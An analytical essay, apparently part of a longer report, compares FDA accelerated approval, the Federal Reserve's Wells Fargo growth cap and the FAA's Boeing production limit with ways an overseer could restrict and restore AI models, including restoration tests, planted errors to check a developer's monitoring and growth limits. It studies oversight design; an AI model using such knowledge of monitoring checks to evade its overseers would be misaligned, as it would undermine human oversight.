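The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, during the HIV epidemic, for serious diseases without good treatments. It lets the agency approve a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. In cancer, this is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink, which matters only if those patients live longer or feel better. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether the drug has the predicted benefit. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, the FDA may withdraw the approval.

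A company with provisional approval has to prove its case twice, but its position is much stronger the second time. Before approval, it earns nothing from the drug until it finishes its trials. Afterwards, it earns money while the promised trial runs, and a bad result could end those sales. If the drug brings in $10 million a month and the company expects the trial to fail, finishing a year late is worth $120 million in sales.

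The evidence also gets harder to collect, because patients who can get a drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo. And patients who believe the drug is helping them will oppose its removal. Some of them may be right, so the FDA has the same reasons for forbearance as a bank supervisor.

### Makena, 2011 to 2023

In February 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a weekly injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. In the trial behind the approval, fewer women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks. The trial was not designed to show that their babies were healthier, and it did not show this. The FDA therefore required a second trial that would also measure illness and death among the babies.

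The drug was withdrawn 12 years after that approval. The dates from October 2020 to the hearing in October 2022 come from *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023), written by the official who ran the hearing. *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023) reports the final decision of April 2023.

| Period | What took the time |
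|---|---|
| 2011 to 2019 | The second trial enrolled nearly four times as many women as the first, most of them outside the United States. It found no effect on early births or on the babies' health |
| 2019 to October 2020 | The FDA reviewed the result, consulted outside advisers and proposed withdrawal |
| October 2020 to August 2021 | The maker asked for a hearing within nine days and sent its evidence by December. The FDA granted the hearing eight months later |
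| August 2021 to October 2022 | The two sides argued over documents and procedure while the FDA assembled a panel of advisers |
| October 2022 | The hearing lasted three days |
| November 2022 to April 2023 | The presiding officer wrote her report, both sides had time to respond, and the FDA withdrew the drug |

The maker, Covis, agreed that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit, which was enough by itself to permit withdrawal. But the FDA did not have to withdraw the drug, because the law uses the word "may", and Covis argued that it should not. It said that women at high risk would lose their only treatment, that pharmacies would mix their own versions under looser manufacturing rules, and that a new trial would be easier to run if the drug stayed on sale. Covis also pointed to an apparent benefit in 87 high-risk women whom it had singled out after the trial, and to two earlier drugs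 that the FDA had left on the market after failed trials.

The advisers voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit to babies and 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market. On whether the evidence showed that the drug prevented early births, 13 voted no and one yes. The remaining member abstained because the evidence didn't show that the drug was ineffective either. Another adviser, Dr Ellenberg, answered that "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work." Nobody would approve a new drug just because it hadn't been shown to be ineffective, but that can seem a reasonable ground for keeping one that women are already taking.

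The advisers disagreed about whether withdrawal would help a new trial. One feared that women would distrust a drug the FDA had removed. The patient representative said that if Makena were on the market, she would find a way to get it rather than join a trial that assigned it at random.

Covis resisted even the final order, offering to withdraw the drug voluntarily after a wind-down period. According to Pink Sheet's *Makena*, the FDA's drug centre refused, partly because a formal order would remove the generic copies at the same time. By then, women had continued to receive the injections for about four years after the failed trial, despite known risks such as blood clots and no demonstrated benefit.

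### How often the evidence arrives

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted up to the end of 2021 still had unfinished trials. That number alone is not alarming, because a quarter of all the approvals dated from 2020 and 2021 (RAPS, *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway*). But 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original deadline, four of them by between 5 and nearly 12 years. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent over $18 billion on the drugs with late trials.

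A finished trial may not settle the question either. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA, examined 129 approved uses of cancer drugs. Forty-six were approved from 2013 to 2017, leaving more than five years for follow-up. The table uses the breakdown from Hayes (2024), *Study*.

| Position by mid-2023 | Approved uses |
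|---|---|
| Full approval, with longer survival and better quality of life | 7 |
| Full approval, with longer survival only | 7 |
| Full approval, with better quality of life only | 6 |
| Full approval, with neither shown | 9 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Still provisional | 7 |

The FDA gave full approval to 63 per cent of these uses, but only 43 per cent had been shown to help patients live longer or better. For the nine uses that make up the difference, the FDA had accepted a second indirect measure in place of the evidence it was waiting for. Some of these drugs may still be useful, since longer survival is hard to demonstrate if, for example, patients in the comparison group later switch to the new drug. But full approvals based on indirect measures seem to be getting more common. None of 28 full approvals between 2013 and 2020 rested on tumour response rates, compared with 7 of 19 between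 2021 and 2023. Edward Cliff, who co-wrote the study, argued in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that the FDA also loses much of its leverage over a company once it grants full approval.

The FDA's own figures look better. According to Citeline's *US FDA Argues Very Few Accelerated Approvals Remain On Market Without Confirmation*, only 6 per cent of products that had held accelerated approval for at least ten years were still on sale without confirmation. Some of those were antibiotics for inhaled anthrax, which nobody can test without an outbreak. This is a fair answer to the charge that companies never finish their trials. But ten years is a long time for a patient with cancer to wait for confirmation, and the figures don't address the criticism of what the FDA accepts as confirmation.

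### The 2022 reform

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. Previously the FDA could ask for this, but one of its senior officials said in RAPS's *FDA and industry support fixes to accelerated approval* that "we couldn't say no" to a drug that met the other criteria. Companies must report their progress every 180 days, and the statute, which GovInfo reproduces, requires the FDA to publish what they report.

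Withdrawal became simpler too. The company gets an explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or a deputy, and a written appeal, but it no longer gets a trial-like hearing. The public can comment, and a panel of advisers must meet only if the company asks and no panel has already considered the case.

The requirement to start confirmatory trials early appears to be working. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect* (2024) found that 10 of the 11 novel products that received accelerated approval in 2023 already had one running or finished. Before the reform, NPR's *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track* (2023) found that 42 per cent of outstanding trials had started more than a year after approval or not at all. The figures aren't directly comparable, since slow trials are overrepresented among outstanding ones, but the gap is large.

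Starting the confirmatory trial early should also produce the evidence sooner. Among cancer drugs, full approval took an average of three years when the trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval and 4.9 years when it started later, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*. Requiring an early start may save less time than the full difference, because better-organised companies may start sooner and finish faster anyway.

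The first drug to go through the new withdrawal process was Pepaxto, a treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. According to the FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024), the agency approved the drug in February 2021 on results from 97 patients, with no comparison group. Ten weeks later, a trial of 495 patients reported that median survival was about five months shorter for those on Pepaxto, although the difference could have been due to chance. In October 2021 the company, Oncopeptides, asked the FDA to withdraw the approval, but it changed its mind in January 2022.

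The FDA formally proposed withdrawing Pepaxto in July 2023 and ordered it in February 2024. Pink Sheet's *New Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Process More Streamlined, Marks Says* (2024) compares these seven months with 30 for Makena and 11 for a use of the cancer drug Avastin. But Pepaxto's withdrawal took 33 months from the failed trial, and most of that time passed before the new process began. The company had stopped selling the drug in October 2021, but the case still took more than 60 meetings at the FDA. A later case could take longer because the law sets no deadlines for the steps of a withdrawal, as AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* (2024) notes.

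A withdrawal in 2026 went faster because the company did not fight it. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that Zepzelca's maker announced a failed trial on 12 June. The FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September, less than four months later. In the trial, patients on Zepzelca alone lived a median of 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 on older chemotherapy, though they had fewer serious side effects. The company kept a separate approval for using the drug earlier in treatment, so it had less to lose by cooperating than Covis did. Even so, Zepzelca had been on sale for the withdrawn use for more than six years, because the trial took that long.

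The FDA can also refuse provisional approval. In September 2026 Merck and Daiichi Sankyo withdrew an application for another lung cancer drug after the FDA found their mid-stage data insufficient. Choudhury reports in *Merck, Daiichi pull US application for second partnered cancer therapy* that a larger trial had almost finished enrolling. Waiting for that trial delays patients' access to the drug if it works, but avoids having to take it off the market if it doesn't.

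The reform doesn't cover studies that the FDA requires after an ordinary approval. In 2021, the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, although its own experts objected to the limited safety data. It required a further safety study of 300 patients to measure liver damage, among other dangers. Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that the study had enrolled only 21 patients by autumn 2025. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug. In April 2026, it proposed to withdraw Tavneos.

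### What early access gave patients

Some patients would also have died sooner if regulators had waited for complete evidence. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated how many years of life older Americans on Medicare gained from 90 cancer approvals granted between 2012 and 2020. About 179,000 patients, who often had few other options, received a drug before its status was settled. Together they gained about 76,000 years of life, an average of five months each.

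The results behind the average were very uneven. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68 per cent of the gain. Fewer than half of the patients took a drug that trials eventually showed to extend life, and 17 per cent took one for a use that the FDA later withdrew. Four of the approvals appear to have shortened lives. Medicare paid an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American health economists commonly treat as good value. These estimates come from a model that applies trial results to ordinary patients. It assumes that drugs without survival data produced no gain, which may understate their benefit.

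Some failures are unavoidable, because a regulator that approved only drugs certain to pass their second trial would also have delayed the melanoma drug. The better criticism is that the failures last too long. Breast cancer approvals without a survival benefit remained provisional for an average of 36 months, compared with 16 months for those with one. Companies have every reason to report good results quickly. In a model by Naci and colleagues, limiting early access to 17 months, about the length of a typical confirmatory trial, reduced the cost per year of life to about $179,000.

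### Indirect measures of AI safety

An AI developer's test results are surrogate endpoints too. A model's resistance to hired attackers matters only if it predicts less harm from real attackers, much as a shrinking tumour matters only if the patient benefits. An overseer that allowed wide release based on such tests could require a follow-up study of actual use, and have the developer start collecting the data before release.

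Studies of AI systems would have to be much faster, though. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports a median of 3.1 years from accelerated approval to full approval, and 3.8 years to withdrawal. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.2 after five months. If a study took as long as those for cancer drugs, hardly anyone would still be using the model by the time it finished, and several untested successors would have replaced it. The overseer would need results within weeks or a few months, and would have to apply an unfavourable result to the successor unless the developer showed that the fault was gone.

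Permission could also expire on a fixed date if the developer had not delivered the promised evidence. The developer would then have to justify continued use, and the overseer would not have to win a case like Makena's to end it. Customers who relied on the model would still ask for an extension, so they would need to know the date before they signed up.

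## Lifting restrictions: how a supervised firm earns its way back

The company behind the invented payment agent lost most of its customers, but it knew it could get them back if the agent passed a test with unseen forged letters and met its target for three more months. Restoration criteria like these largely determine whether a restriction corrects a company or only punishes it, because a company has little reason to pay for repairs if it doesn't know which ones would count. The overseer also needs criteria it can verify. Without them, it has no good answer to customers and politicians who want the product back, and it may settle for less than it first demanded, as the US government did when it let Fable 5 and Mythos 5 return.

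Two American regulators have recently limited a large company's growth until it could show that it had reformed. The Federal Reserve capped the size of the bank Wells Fargo for seven years and then removed the cap in one step, while the FAA has been gradually relaxing its cap on Boeing's production.

### Wells Fargo, 2018 to 2025

In 2016 the public learned that Wells Fargo's employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The Federal Reserve had found basic weaknesses in the bank's risk management in 2012 and had spent five years sending it confidential letters, according to *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee. On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve publicly barred the bank from growing beyond its end-of-2017 assets of $1.95 trillion until it improved its governance and controls. The bank could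 keep accepting deposits and making consumer loans, according to the announcement, *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018). Four directors also had to leave by the end of the year.

The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) required the bank to submit two plans within 60 days, one for the board's oversight of managers and one for managing compliance and operational risk, which covers failures of staff, processes and systems. Before the growth limit could end, the Federal Reserve had to accept the plans, the bank had to "adopt and implement" them, and an outside expert had to review the result. Ending the rest of the order also depended on a second outside review, which would later examine whether the improvements worked and would last.

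Wells Fargo expected to finish within about a year. Its first plans, in April 2018, were so "materially incomplete" that Federal Reserve staff could not evaluate them. The bank submitted new plans in October after two extensions, and the Federal Reserve rejected them the following March, partly because they contained errors and "illogical timeframes". The committee's Republicans blamed different politicians for the scandal but agreed about the plans. Their report, *Uniquely Flawed* (2020), finds that the bank's submissions to its regulators typically amounted to "a plan for a plan" and were frequently late or incomplete.

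The bank had little excuse for not knowing what the Federal Reserve wanted, since Fed staff met its managers every week to explain. The bank's leaders seem to have cared more about finishing quickly than about fixing the problems. They had asked for a deadline of September 2018 for the first outside review, although the bank's own auditors warned that this schedule left too little time to check whether the changes worked. In April 2019 the chief risk officer told colleagues she had heard that "corners are being cut" in mapping the bank's processes. The chief executive, Tim Sloan, had announced his resignation a week earlier.

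Most of the repair work happened under Charles Scharf, who took over in late 2019. Levitt describes in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* how the bank hired thousands of people to strengthen its controls and spent years looking for gaps in its processes. One gap had been discovered when a manager looked into a complaint about an account balance and found a heap of unopened deposit bags in a branch closet. Each repair took months. The executive responsible then faced a panel that scored the work from 1 to 100 and sent it back if the score was too low.

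The bank and the Federal Reserve also spent months agreeing on what "adopt and implement" meant, which they should have done before signing the order. Banking Dive reports that the bank was still carrying out its plan two years after the Federal Reserve reportedly approved it. The bank submitted the outside review in September 2024, and the Federal Reserve announced the end of the limit on 3 June 2025.

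Replacing four directors had not been enough, and the bank made little progress until it also had a new chief executive. That fits the result from North Carolina's schools, where the step that clearly worked was changing who was in charge. But this is only one bank, and Scharf also had more time than Sloan.

### A penalty that grows by itself

*Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues* (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018) reported that Wells Fargo at first expected the limit to reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million. Seven years later, Levitt put the missed profits at about $36 billion. The Daily Upside's *Unshackled Wells Fargo Fights to Regain Momentum Lost in Penalty Box* cites a later Bloomberg estimate of $39 billion.

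A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Refinitiv (2023) estimated that the bank would have had $650 billion more in assets by then if it had kept pace with its main rivals. It usually earned about 1 per cent a year on its assets, so the gap was costing it $6.5 billion a year. If the gap had widened steadily from zero over five years, forgone earnings by early 2023 were half of 5 × $6.5 billion, or about $16 billion. At $6.5 billion a year, the bank missed another $16 billion by June 2025, for a total of $32 billion. The same method gives $4 billion after two and a half years, which matches the estimate Banking Dive reported at that point. The published totals are higher, probably because the gap kept widening after 2023 and banks earned more once interest rates rose.

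These figures exclude what the bank spent on repairs. They also measure the cost to Wells Fargo rather than to the country, since competitors presumably picked up much of the business.

A month's delay therefore cost the bank roughly $30 million in 2018 but $540 million by 2023, even though the Federal Reserve had taken no further action. This partly solves the problem of the distant sanction, because the company can't profit by waiting to see whether the overseer is willing to escalate, and the overseer only has to keep the existing restriction in place.

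But pressure alone did not enable Wells Fargo to fix its problems. Less than three weeks after the order, its chair wrote that the bank's viability might depend on satisfying regulators by 2019, so indifference does not explain the poor plans that followed. A smaller restriction had worked much faster in 2016. The bank had twice failed to produce an acceptable plan for winding itself down in a crisis, and the Federal Reserve barred it from certain acquisitions and from setting up new international units. It submitted an acceptable plan within months, but it had only one document to correct then, compared with thousands of processes after 2018.

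The growth limit spared most but not all existing customers. *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order* reports that the bank pushed out $15 billion of other financial institutions' deposits to stay under the limit. When the government launched emergency loans for small businesses during the pandemic, Wells Fargo calculated that it could arrange only $10 billion of them. The Federal Reserve made a narrow exception, but the programme's first $349 billion ran out within days, and by then the bank had arranged only about $120 million. An overseer that limits growth should decide in advance how to grant emergency exceptions.

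### What counted as proof

The Federal Reserve gave the public little evidence that the bank had changed. Its two-page *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order* finds that the bank had met the conditions, but contains no figures on complaints, failed controls or harmed customers. The Federal Reserve (2025) added that it had examined the repairs and the outside assessments, and had itself assessed how the bank managed risk.

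All the conditions concerned plans, their adoption and a review of them. The Federal Reserve was right to ask for a system that could find any kind of fault, rather than rely on a count of false accounts. That count could have fallen to zero while the bank's other misconduct continued, including unneeded car insurance, unjustified mortgage charges and illegal repossession of cars belonging to members of the armed forces. A critic could still say that the bank met the conditions with paperwork. The Federal Reserve could also have published some evidence that the system was finding faults, such as the share of problems that the bank discovered before a customer or regulator did.

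Some people suspected that politics might decide whether the limit was lifted. Senator Elizabeth Warren had argued that even a vote on lifting it would set a dangerous precedent, because another regulator had just taken action over the bank's controls against money laundering. Those controls are part of compliance, so her objection had some merit. The limit also ended under a new administration that favoured lighter regulation. The best evidence that the decision was not political is that Michael Barr, who had run the Federal Reserve's bank supervision until February 2025, agreed with it. Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) quotes him calling it "successful remediation to the required standard". He added that good management, an active board and strict supervision would have to continue.

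The sequence of the last two steps is harder to defend, because the bank could expand before regulators had confirmed that its improvements would last. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the 2018 order on 5 March 2026, after the second outside review. By then the bank had been free to grow for nine months. Its assets had reached $2.15 trillion by the end of 2025, according to *Wells Fargo posts fastest assets growth among US G-Sibs*, about 10 per cent above the old limit.

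### Boeing gets four more aircraft a month

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production to 42 planes* (2025) reports that four key bolts were missing and that the FAA responded with an unprecedented limit of 38 new 737 MAX aircraft a month. The agency was now concerned with how carefully Boeing's factory assembled the aircraft, rather than with the design it had certified in 2017.

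The limit had little direct effect in its first year. Newsday reports that production fell well below 38 in 2024 because of investigations and a strike that stopped work for almost eight weeks. Boeing reached the limit only in the second quarter of 2025, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. Until then, a delay in lifting the limit did the company no harm beyond what its other troubles had already done, so little of any improvement can be credited to the limit.

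In 2024, Boeing and the FAA agreed to track six indicators of how well production was going, including hours spent redoing work, shortages of parts and the number of unfinished jobs that move down the line with an aircraft. A factory can count these every week, long before an accident. The absence of accidents would be much weaker evidence that production is sound. At 42 aircraft a month, Boeing builds about 500 a year. By the rule of three, even if none of those aircraft lost a door plug, as many as one in 170 could still have the fault.

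The FAA lifted its restrictions on Boeing in stages. From 29 September 2025, it let the company issue the final safety certificates for some of its own 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again, but only in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the others (FAA, 2025). On 17 October, it raised the production limit to 42 after inspectors had reviewed the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025). FLYING's *Boeing Allowed to Increase 737 Max Production* reports that Boeing's chief executive expected a later increase to about 47.

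The FAA alternated weeks with Boeing to free its inspectors for more work on the production lines. The arrangement is also a useful test of Boeing's inspections. Boeing's staff and the FAA's see similar aircraft from the same factories, so if Boeing's staff find far fewer faults in their weeks, they are probably missing some.

Boeing's increase from 38 to 42 aircraft a month was about 10 per cent, the same as Wells Fargo's growth in the seven months after its limit ended. But Boeing had to ask again before going past 42, while Wells Fargo needed no permission to grow further. Approving growth in steps is better when a regulator can measure quality quickly, because each increase tests whether the company's fixes still work at higher output. But it takes more of the regulator's time, and a company can behave well only until the last step. Steps also don't help if they are too easy to pass.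 Waymo's return to Californian freeways, for example, lasted only about four months.

### A repaired model is a new model

Wells Fargo was still the same bank after its reforms, and evidence from one year was some guide to the next. A repaired AI model, however, is a new version, so the overseer again has to decide how much of the old record still applies.

How much of the model's earlier record still counts depends on the repair. If the developer leaves the model alone and adds a separate filter, earlier tests of the model's abilities still hold, and the overseer can concentrate on the filter, including how often it blocks harmless requests. If the developer retrains the model, the overseer should treat most of the old record as out of date. If the developer returns to an earlier version, that version already has a record, although attackers may have learned new tricks since.

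A restoration test should start by confirming that the old version fails, since otherwise a pass by the new version wouldn't show that the repair worked. The new version would then be tested on variants of the fault that its developer had not seen. Both versions could then work through the same recorded tasks from real customers, without being able to act on them, which might expose faults the repair introduced. The overseer should also plant a few known errors in the traffic to check that the developer's monitoring catches them and that the alert arrives.

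Even then, only real use can show whether the error rate is low enough. Suppose the overseer of the payment agent wants 95 per cent confidence that the repaired agent makes at most one wrong payment in 10,000. Each organisation makes 2,000 payments in three months. The table compares an agent whose true error rate is now half the target with one that still makes two wrong payments in 10,000, the same rate as before the rollback.

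| Organisations in the trial | Wrong payments allowed | Chance that the repaired agent passes | Chance that the unrepaired agent passes | Expected loss if the repair failed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% | 0.03% | €8,000 |
| 60 | 6 | 61% | Almost 0 | €24,000 |
| 200 | 29 | 98% | Almost 0 | €80,000 |

Running the trial with 60 of the 200 organisations is a reasonable compromise, especially if the overseer extends the trial after a narrow failure instead of starting again. A trial with only 20 would usually reject a good agent, while a trial with all 200 would require the overseer to lift the restriction before knowing whether it should. Partial restoration is a cautious way to end a restriction, and it may also be the only way for the overseer to get enough evidence.

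However, the developer may want to replace the agent before the three-month trial ends. Evidence about the developer would still be useful after the next release. An overseer could ask how many faults the company found before outsiders did, whether it reported them on time and whether its rollback worked when somebody tried it. Wells Fargo's criteria concerned how the bank was run, so they are a better model for this than a count of aircraft, provided that the overseer also tests each new version.

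A growth limit would put pressure on an AI company much sooner than it did on Wells Fargo. The bank's main rivals grew by a third in five years, or about 6 per cent a year. In a market that doubles every year, a company that can't grow loses half its share in 12 months. But the limit would have to cover new models, because otherwise the company could give its existing customers a more powerful one.
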